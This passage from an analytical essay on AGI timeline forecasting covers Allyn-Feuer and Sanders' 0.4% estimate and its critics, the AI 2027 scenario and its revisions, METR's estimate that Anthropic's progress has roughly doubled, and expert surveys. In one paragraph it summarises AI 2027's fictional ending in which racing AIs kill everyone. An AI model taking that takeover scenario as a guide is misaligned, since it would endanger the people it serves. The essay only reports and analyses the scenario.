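Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recognize that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is likely to produce a small number, so they ask whether theirs is a trick. They cite Silver's estimate as an example of the danger.

They say they haven't overlooked alternative routes, since none of their steps depends on a particular algorithm or design. Their one firm technical assumption is that AGI will run on ordinary semiconductor chips. They put the chance that a replacement could be ready in time below 1%, because major transistor improvements have taken 12 to 40 years to go from prototype to mass production.

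They also say their probabilities really are conditional. In a world close to AGI, they expect companies to build chip factories much faster than today, which raises the probability of that step. They also expect more regulation and a higher risk of war, because countries without AGI may feel threatened by one that is about to have it.

The 41% estimate for 2100 is meant to show that the method can give a high answer when there is enough time. It does show that multiplying ten stages doesn't always produce a tiny number. But the 2100 estimate is high because seven of its nine probabilities are 90% or more, so it can't show whether the much lower figures for 2043 are correct.

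In an appendix, the authors argue that 0.4% is less extreme than it sounds. They list twenty ways the world could fail to reach transformative AGI by 2043 and two ways it could reach it, which suggests a starting probability of 2 in 22, or 9%. They admit that a list of twenty successes and two failures would have suggested 91%. This is the unpacking effect that Tversky and Koehler described, so the count is not evidence for a high or a low probability.

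### Objections and replies

The estimate drew a long discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Sanders answered many of the critics. The most damaging objection was that several of the steps aren't separate requirements, because algorithms, computing power and robots can partly replace one another. A better algorithm needs fewer chips, and a more capable AI can do useful work with a cruder robot.

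Suppose a project succeeds if the total of five independent scores is above average. It has a 50% chance of success, but requiring *each* score to be above average gives 1/2⁵, or 3%. Sanders replied that the estimate uses conditional probabilities. That doesn't answer the objection, because the 3% is also a correct product of conditional probabilities. It is the probability that every score is above average, while the project can also succeed when high scores make up for low ones. The 16% step does allow efficient software to make up for slow chips, but the other steps mostly don't allow this kind of compensation.

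Critics also had trouble working out what some steps meant. One asked whether most of the work would already have been done if AGI labor cost less than $25 an hour. Sanders invited critics to supply their own probabilities for the ten steps, but this critic declined because the events were too unclear.

Another objection was that the five steps about delays cover disasters that could push AGI past 2043 but no surprises that could bring it forward. A critic suggested three: an international race like the one to the Moon, scientific breakthroughs by an AI that is brilliant but too expensive for ordinary work, and an investment boom. If each has a 5% chance of producing AGI by 2043 when it would otherwise arrive too late, the total probability rises from 0.4% to about 14%. Even 1% each would raise it to about 3%.

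Sanders called it very reasonable to include such possibilities and agreed that they would give much higher numbers. But the 5% figures are guesses too, and a boom can't easily get a project finished on time if it would otherwise be decades late. The calculation does show that the 0.4% is a poor guide to the overall probability unless other routes are almost impossible.

The probability for war may also not be fully conditional on the earlier steps. If those steps have happened, the world has already expanded chip production enormously, so Taiwan should matter less than it does today. Sanders accepted that the figure might rely too much on where factories were in 2023.

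The deepest disagreement was about whether AI would speed up its own development. Critics thought that even an expensive AGI would accelerate research on algorithms, chips and robots, making most of the remaining steps easier. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that steam engines, electricity and computers each helped people produce more of the same technology without causing explosive growth. Sanders added that money and computing power limit AI companies more than a shortage of clever people does. If AI did half the work at a laboratory with 400 employees, the laboratory could do the work of 800, which he didn't think would transform the field. Critics answered that an AI worker can run day and night, and that a company can copy it as soon as it learns something useful.

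### The technical steps after three years

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on all five technical steps, and most of it favors higher probabilities.

**Algorithms (60%).** In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that AI was missing something fundamental, since it still couldn't replace drivers or radiologists. By spring 2025, Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week. AI has also progressed from Olympiad mathematics to unsolved research problems. 60% now looks low for a deadline in 2043, though this progress doesn't prove that the same methods will extend to nearly all jobs. Sanders had already said that higher figures were completely reasonable.

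**Learning speed (40%).** Language models learn to program in months by practicing on huge numbers of tasks in parallel while computers check their answers. This step requires that kind of shortcut, which works well for jobs done on a computer. Sanders gave teaching children to swim as a hard case, because practice is slow and mistakes are dangerous. Such jobs are still the main reason to doubt that AI will learn *nearly all* work quickly, although an AI that had mastered research might find ways to learn them too.

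**Running costs (16%).** When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it charged $10 for a million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces 360,000 in an hour, which costs $3.60. Long documents and repeated attempts raise the cost, and an AI that could do every job might need a much larger model. But that hourly cost would have to rise about sevenfold to reach $25, and roughly 70,000-fold to reach the $250,000 that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated for a brain's worth of computing.

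In 2023 a critic proposed a similar check using self-driving cars. If driving uses a tenth of the brain, the authors' figures imply that it should take at least 10¹⁹ calculations a second. The critic estimated that self-driving cars used about 10¹⁴. Waymo has reported fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, so AI seems to need only about 1/100,000 of the implied computing for this task. The "tenth of the brain" is only a guess, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the comparison with neurons to hold.

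**Robots (60%).** Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated that a robot lasting 20,000 hours could cost up to $200,000. Prices are already far lower. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for a household humanoid at $20,000, though it planned to have human operators guide the robot remotely through chores it couldn't yet do alone. The estimate requires about 40 million robots a year, and manufacturers shipped somewhat more than 10,000 humanoids in 2025. Reaching that rate by 2042 would take growth of about 60% a year. This evidence gives little reason to move far from 60%.

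**Chips and power (46%).** Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called 50% annual growth in Nvidia's data-center revenue "blistering" and thought that sustaining it until 2042 would be aggressive. That revenue rose almost thirteenfold, from about $16 billion a year in early 2023 to an annual rate of about $205 billion in the quarter ending in October 2025. Growth of 50% a year would have tripled it. Wafer production grew more slowly than revenue because Nvidia also raised its chip prices. Electric power may now be harder to secure than chips, since new data centers often wait years for a grid connection. Even so, the investment that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted would come has started early.

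The disagreement about self-acceleration is unresolved. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, which is more acceleration than the examples of steam and electricity would suggest. But the estimate covers only one company, and a doubling is far from the explosive growth some critics expect.

### Which steps drive the result

Raising one probability in a product to 100% multiplies the result by one divided by that probability. The 16% for running costs can therefore change the answer by a factor of more than six, while the 95% for economic depression can hardly change it at all. The table uses illustrative higher values for the technical steps and leaves the other probabilities as they were:

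| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Learning speed from 40% to 80% | 0.8% |
| Chips and power from 46% to 90% | 0.8% |
| Running costs from 16% to 80% | 2.0% |
| Running costs and learning speed | 4.0% |
| Those two, plus chips and power | 7.8% |
| Those three, plus algorithms from 60% to 90% | 12% |
| Those four, with robots certain or unnecessary | 20% |

Running costs matter most, and the evidence against the original figure is also strongest there, but no single correction brings the total near 10%. It takes four changes to reach the lower part of the judges' range, which is why Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered their conclusion robust. A critic would answer that the four changes are not independent, because AI progress faster than the two assumed would raise all four probabilities at once, as in the common-cause example earlier.

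The five possible delays limit the estimate to 38% even if every technical step is certain. That limit assumes that AGI would otherwise arrive shortly before 2043, so a delay of a few years would miss the deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that anyone who expects AGI within five or ten years should give delays much less weight.

The strict definition also keeps the estimate low. An AI that automates AI research needs neither robots nor enough chips to do a tenth of the world's work. Removing those two steps and keeping the other eight unchanged raises the estimate from 0.4% to 1.4%. Also using the higher values for algorithms, learning speed and running costs raises it to 22%. Sanders agreed that a looser definition would have a higher probability, so someone who accepts the 0.4% for transformative AGI can still expect automated AI research well before 2043.

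## AI 2027 and its revisions: a detailed near-term scenario tested against events

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, describes a single path to transformative AGI month by month, whereas Allyn-Feuer and Sanders looked for steps that every path must include. A fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI that takes over the company's programming early in 2027, then its research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. In one of the two endings, a race with China continues and the AIs kill everyone. In the other, a slowdown gives researchers time to make the AIs safe.

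The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and repeated the process. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They said their goal was predictive accuracy, but compared the task to predicting how a third world war starting in 2027 would go.

### The story and its central claim

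AI 2027's exact story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it had only thirty details, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chance of all of them coming true would be about 1 in 800. One important detail has already failed to come true. In the story, the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) saw no sign of this in August.

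The central claim of AI 2027 is that AI will take over AI research within a few years, and that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence. This could be true whichever company builds it first, whatever China does, and even if it happens in 2029.

The team considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median estimates were later, some in the early 2030s. Astral Codex Ten suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a 20% chance that events would move faster.

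A scenario written one step at a time can move even faster than the date the writer considers most likely. Suppose each of five stages has a 50% chance of taking 3 months, a 30% chance of taking 6, and a 20% chance of taking 12. A writer who picks the most likely length for every stage gets a total of 15 months, which has only a 3% chance of happening. The most likely total is 27 months, because at least one stage will probably take 12 months.

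### The model behind the dates

The team also published a model for the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the work of a company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods has four steps:

1. Start with METR's measurements of AI's *time horizon*. A horizon of one hour means that AI usually succeeds at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour.
2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need.
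3. Use the rate at which the horizon has been doubling to calculate when AI will get there.
4. Bring the date forward to allow for AI speeding up AI research along the way.

The other method estimates when AI will reach the top score on a set of research-engineering tests, then adds time for each gap between the tests and a real programming job. A simulation repeats the calculations with many different inputs to produce a range of dates.

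The third step has a large effect on the answer. Lifland originally gave a 45% chance that the doublings would keep getting faster even without help from AI. In that case, the model makes each doubling 10% shorter than the one before. If the first takes T months, n doublings take 10T(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which can never exceed 10T. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months:

| Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 6 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
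|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 months | 39 months |
| 20 | 120 months | 53 months |
| 40 | 240 months | 59 months |

On the faster curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 60 months. The starting point makes little difference on this curve. If today's AI could only do tasks a thousandth as long, it would need about ten more doublings to catch up, which would delay the superhuman coder by 14 months on the faster curve, compared with five years on the ordinary one.

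### titotal's critique

In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2025) examined the model's code and objected to its basic structure as well as its inputs. The critique challenged the justification for the faster curve and the way the model adjusts for AI's help with research. It also described six accounts of AI progress that fit the same data, so a good fit is weak evidence for any one of the dates they imply.

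Lifland checked the critique for errors before publication and had already released an updated model. titotal thought the update answered some of the objections but not most of them. Lifland replied that publishing the least bad model available is still useful, because it shows where a forecast comes from and gives others something to criticize or improve. The team also defended the faster curve, arguing that going from one-day to two-day tasks may require more new skills than going from one-year to two-year tasks, so later doublings could be easier.

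The team has since accepted part of the criticism. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what horizon would be enough to automate programming, and people disagree strongly about the shape of the curve. The original model gave a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder. Lifland had never fully trusted the model and chose a median of 2030 to allow for mistakes in it, and now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

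### Nineteen months of revisions

The team's forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026:

| Date of forecast | What changed |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion is 2028 |
| December 2025 | A new model puts full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than the old model did |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
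| August 2026 | Dates move slightly earlier, and Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The whole team thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

The rows cover different milestones, so the differences between them don't measure exactly how far the team's forecasts moved. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines full coding automation as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The superhuman AI researcher milestone requires AI to replace the company's scientists as well.

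*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of the December delay to the team's lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated. Eleven months later, the size of that speedup surprised the team.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

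Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR concluded that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

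Some of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the evidence from public models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace. The internal models make that explanation much harder to defend.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The assessment covers well-specified tasks, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the findings may not apply to more complex real-world work.

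Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR saw the removed evidence and took it into account, so its conclusion doesn't rest on the public benchmarks alone. But METR also acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, observes that the reasons for the 80% are among the removed parts.

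### How the team reached 2027

From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate (roughly, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.7). They calculated that this acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model, with Kokotajlo's inputs, had produced a probability below 4% for a speed-up that large by November 2026.

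Such a surprise is a reason to doubt both the model and the measurement. Suppose METR would report a speed-up this large 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Someone who fully trusted the model's 4% should then give the speed-up only a 25% chance of being real. The team instead concluded that the model was wrong, which makes sense if they never trusted it that much. They looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion.

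Their new forecasts combine several methods, which give these dates for a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgment about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much researchers say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI can do | Late 2027 |
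| Extend the growing speed-up from each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model of self-improvement by Davidson, assuming that better software alone can sustain the acceleration | During 2027 |
| Keep only the full model's simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | Median of February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods share much of their evidence, and several use only data from Anthropic. An error in that data would move many of the dates together. The February date is weaker still because it comes from the small fraction of simulated futures that matched a result that was very unlikely under the model. When the team also required the simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

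Overall, the team forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Individual members also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That AI would be better than the top human experts at virtually every task, including AI research, so it can't arrive before a superhuman AI researcher does. If someone gives the AI researcher a 75% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and the broader AI a 50% chance, they must think there is a two-thirds chance that the broader AI will arrive by then if the AI researcher does.

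### How much the METR estimate supports

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's work has no bearing on that two-thirds. The work concerns the automation of AI research, which people who expect superintelligence much later often accept will happen. They doubt that AI will then quickly master other fields, where data can be slow to collect and success hard to measure. Evidence that AI research is accelerating gives them little reason to drop that doubt.

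There is also a dispute about whether AI caused most of the acceleration. Cotra calculates how much faster researchers must be working to produce it. Training compute has kept growing at its old rate, so doubling overall progress requires software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if experiments and labor matter equally, labor must speed up by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported twelve times.

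Tadepalli finds such numbers hard to believe. By his calculation, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. OpenAI asked its staff a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount to keep the newest AI rather than return to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. That probably underestimates AI's whole contribution, because GPT-5.2 already helped researchers, but it is far below twelve.

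Computing power for experiments could explain the difference. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute but did not rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI triples effective labor and nothing else changes, progress becomes 1.8 times as fast. If the company also triples its experiment compute, progress becomes 3 times as fast. A company whose researchers have more ideas to test has a strong reason to buy that compute, and Tadepalli estimates that accounting for these purchases reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%. If overall progress is 1.9 times as fast, a 50% share would mean that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.45 instead of 1.7.

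This would weaken the case for an intelligence explosion more than the case for automated research arriving soon. Faster progress brings automated research closer whatever the cause, at least while the cause lasts. But a self-sustaining explosion requires AI's own contribution to keep growing, and a company can't increase its spending on experiments faster and faster forever. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but only moderate evidence that an explosion will follow, since shortages of computing power could still limit it.

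### Removing the "no slowdown" assumption

All the November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Lifland and colleagues had acknowledged that their supplementary material implied the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, when some of them had assumed there would be none. In November they also called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would be the kind of slowdown their forecasts exclude.

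To get an unconditional forecast, a reader has to add a probability for a slowdown and a probability that the AI arrives on time anyway. The table does this for AI that automates all white-collar work before 2028. It assumes, for illustration, that such AI still has a 5% chance of arriving in time if there is a slowdown:

| Chance of a substantial slowdown | If the team's 35% is right | If the team's 65% is right |
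|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 59% |
| 30% | 26% | 47% |
| 50% | 20% | 35% |

With a 30% chance of a slowdown, for example, 65% becomes 0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 5% = 47%.

This calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether AI is advancing quickly or slowly, but governments and companies are more likely to intervene when progress alarms them. Suppose that in 50 of 100 possible futures, the AI would arrive before 2028 if nobody intervened. Suppose also that somebody intervenes in 40% of those fast futures and 10% of the others, and that intervention always delays the AI past the deadline. Slowdowns then occur in 25 of the 100 futures. Multiplying the remaining 75% by 50% gives about 38 futures in which the AI arrives in time, but the correct number is 30, because 20 of the 25 slowdowns occur in fast futures.

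It is therefore most useful to estimate how likely a slowdown is *if AI is about to reach the milestone*. In the example, that probability is 40%, and 50% × 60% gives the correct 30%. The slowdown also has to come early enough. If a superhuman AI researcher could arrive in mid-2027, an agreement that takes effect in 2028 would not change the forecast.

A forecast that is conditional on "no slowdown" is also harder to score. If a pause happens, nobody will learn whether the team was right about what AI would have done without it. If companies slow down only a little, people may disagree about whether the condition was met.

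### How the scenario has scored

The team estimates the pace of real progress relative to the scenario, where 100% means exactly on schedule. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found a pace of about 65% for the measurable predictions and judged most of the others to be on schedule. By August, with more data and a changed list of predictions, the team's estimate had risen to 70–90%.

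The scenario's move from automated coding to superintelligence takes all of 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, the same events would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. At 90%, they would run from spring 2027 to spring 2028. These dates assume a constant pace.

The pace also depends on how the graders combine the predictions. In February, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Because the authors graded their own work, an outside check is useful. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. The predictions had been made only five months ahead, so a one-month delay meant a pace of about 80%. They were also the easiest predictions to check.

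Individual predictions missed in both directions:

- **Revenue.** The scenario has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.
- **China's position.** The scenario puts the best Chinese models about six months behind the American leader. By August 2026, the capabilities index suggested a gap of about four months.
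- **Security.** By this stage of the story, OpenBrain can protect itself against criminal gangs and insiders. The team doubts that Anthropic or OpenAI can yet do so.
- **Public attention.** The team calls this its biggest error, since the survey measure it had chosen showed no increase in how much the public cared about AI.

Most of these matches are weak evidence for the central claim, because someone who expected no intelligence explosion could have made many of the same predictions by extending existing trends. If the record so far had an 80% chance of occurring given an explosion by 2029 and a 60% chance otherwise, it should raise a 20% belief in the explosion only to 25%. Kokotajlo has said that the first two years of the scenario are close to an ordinary extrapolation and that things "go wild" only after that.

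The speed-up of AI research is more informative because it is where the scenario departs from ordinary trends. In February 2026, it was the scenario's worst result, at 17% of what the team had predicted. The team later attributed part of the shortfall to overestimating the speed-up at the start of the scenario. If METR's November estimate is right, the same measure has gone from far behind the scenario to five months ahead of it in nine months. That is better evidence for the central claim than any revenue figure, but it comes from one company and depends on evidence the public can't see. It also covers only the period before AI takes over the research, while the scenario's boldest prediction is about the months that follow.

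## What expert surveys show when the same milestone is asked about in different ways

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* come from a few people who share much of their evidence, while surveys gather the views of thousands of researchers. Surveyors can also word the same question differently for different respondents and check whether the answers match.

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which drew responses from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the results in 2025.

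### Every task or every occupation

Respondents received one of two questions at random. Of these, 1,714 estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Another 774 estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do the work of every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both questions were about what machines could do, whether or not anyone used them.

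An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The task milestone therefore can't come much before the occupation milestone, and might come later, since some tasks aren't part of anyone's job. The researchers' combined forecasts had them in the opposite order:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
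|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The 69-year gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because it exceeded sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023. No individual gave contradictory answers, since each person, like the forecasters in Istanbul, saw only one of the questions.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but one possibility they suggest is the order of the questions. Before the occupation group gave a date for all occupations, they gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. This may have produced an unpacking effect by reminding them of obstacles. It also directed their attention to the hardest occupations, and the hardest one determines the date for all of them. The task group had no such prompt and may have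 pictured a typical task instead of the hardest one.

The word "occupation" may also have brought physical work to mind more readily than "task" did, or made respondents think about employers actually replacing their staff, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

Finally, only the task group was told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". This assumption can't plausibly explain the whole gap. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) calculates that the occupation forecast reaches 20% in 2051, when the task forecast is already above 50%. If the two milestones are the same and the assumption explains the whole gap, researchers must have thought that a disruption severe enough to prevent automation by 2051 was at least 60% likely.

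Surveyors could test these explanations by giving the task group the same list of occupations first, or by asking the same people both questions. Until someone does, there is no good reason to treat either date as the researchers' real opinion. According to Adamczewski, the task date has received far more attention. The surveyors wrote in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that their headline date "biasedly" left out the occupation answers.

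### Asking for a year or for a probability

The survey also varied the form of the answer. Half the respondents gave the number of years until they would assign a 10%, 50% or 90% chance to a milestone (the fixed-probabilities format). The other half gave the chance that it would happen within a set number of years, such as 10, 20 or 40 (the fixed-years format). Anyone with a settled opinion should give compatible answers in both formats. These are the median answers before any statistical processing, from Adamczewski:

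| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

The typical researcher put the chance of full automation within twenty years at 50%, 30%, below 10%, or 2%, depending on which version of the survey they received.

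Asking for probabilities consistently produces later forecasts than asking for years. In the fitted forecasts for every task, the 50% point was 34 years away when researchers gave probabilities for fixed years, and 17 years away when they gave years for fixed probabilities. For retail salespeople, the median chance of automation by 2043 was 50%, but when researchers had to name the year in which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% of them chose 2043 or earlier.

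One possible reason is that the fixed-years format lets people answer 0%, while the fixed-probabilities format makes them name a date even for a 10% chance. The years in the question may also suggest what range the surveyors consider reasonable. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight them equally.

Format can matter even more when the probabilities are tiny. In a 2023 survey about human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million, smaller by a factor of 750,000, when they answered as "1 in X" and saw the odds of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, for comparison.

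### One set of answers, several headline dates

Turning thousands of answers into one forecast requires further choices. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. Adamczewski instead used the median, fitted curves that pass exactly through each person's answers, and combined the task and occupation questions:

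| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, every task | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Adamczewski's method, both questions combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Two analyses of the same survey give different chances of full automation by the late 2040s, about 50% in one and 20% in the other. The change of curve has little effect on this gap.

The choice between mean and median matters because researchers disagree so much. If three people put the chance of automation by some date at 0%, 5% and 85%, the mean is 30% and the median is 5%. The mean reflects the third person's strong belief in early automation, but the median would still be 5% if that person had answered 6%. When researchers estimated the chance that every occupation would be automated by 2100, many answered near 0% and many others near 100%, so no single number describes the group well.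 Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice.

Combining the two questions makes sense if they describe the same event and differ only in wording. If respondents understood them as different events, the combined date is not a forecast of either one. Adamczewski's most useful recommendation, to publish the range of opinion alongside the typical view, applies either way. A quarter of researchers gave automation by 2048 a chance below 1%, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

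Changes over time are easier to interpret than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts has kept almost the same wording, so any bias from the wording is probably similar in each survey. Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. In the previous six years, the task date had moved by only one year. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which covers the survey run in 2024, summarizes respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

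### A conditional date for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the industry. It also surveys superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and the public. The panel's eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, six months before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

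For this wave, AGI meant a commercially available AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that such a system exists. They then gave dates, assuming this happens. The median expert gave a probability of 80%, and dates with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier, 50% of 2050 or earlier, and 75% of 2065 or earlier. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

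It would be easy to read this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, but the dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. The chain rule puts it back:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. The unconditional median is therefore around 2057, seven years after the published date.

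These products are only approximate because the expert with the median answer to one question may not be the expert with the median answer to the other. Both of the invented three-person panels below have medians of 80% and 50%:

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1: Ana | 95% | 50% | 48% |
| Panel 1: Ben | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Panel 1: Chloe | 30% | 10% | 3% |
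| **Panel 1 median** | **80%** | **50%** | **48%** |
| Panel 2: Dev | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Panel 2: Eva | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Panel 2: Finn | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| **Panel 2 median** | **80%** | **50%** | **20%** |

To get the right answer, an analyst has to multiply each person's two probabilities before taking the median. The first panel is probably more realistic, since people who are confident that AGI will come at all also tend to expect it sooner.

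The date is also when a majority *agrees* that AGI exists, which may be some time after the first system qualifies. Someone who expects AGI in 2045, followed by three years of argument about it, should answer 2048. LEAP is a three-year project, so the vote is hypothetical for most of the dates in question.

The LEAP forecast is hard to reconcile with the 2023 survey. LEAP's AGI is a much easier target than machines that do every task, since it leaves out physical work, can fail at a tenth of the tasks, and can cost more than a person. LEAP's experts had also seen two and a half more years of AI progress. Yet they give the easier target about a 40% chance by 2050, while respondents to the 2023 survey gave the harder one a 50% chance by 2047. The wait for a majority and the lack of an assumption that science continues undisrupted could each explain part of this. So could the inclusion of people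 who aren't AI researchers in LEAP, and the use of medians, which give less weight than means to a minority who expect AGI soon.

Experts' answers also differ when they are asked about AI's consequences instead of its capabilities. LEAP asked how AI in 2040 will rank on a scale of technologies that Nate Silver devised. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that it will be comparable to agriculture and an 11% chance that it will be comparable to the rise of humans. Together these make 35%, well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The forecasts are compatible because AI could have effects that large without meeting the definition of AGI, but LEAP's AGI dates are therefore a poor substitute for a forecast of transformative AI.

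### Choosing the best match among three scenarios

LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, presented three detailed scenarios for AI capabilities at the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid. In the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee in some homes. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, completes years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer by itself.

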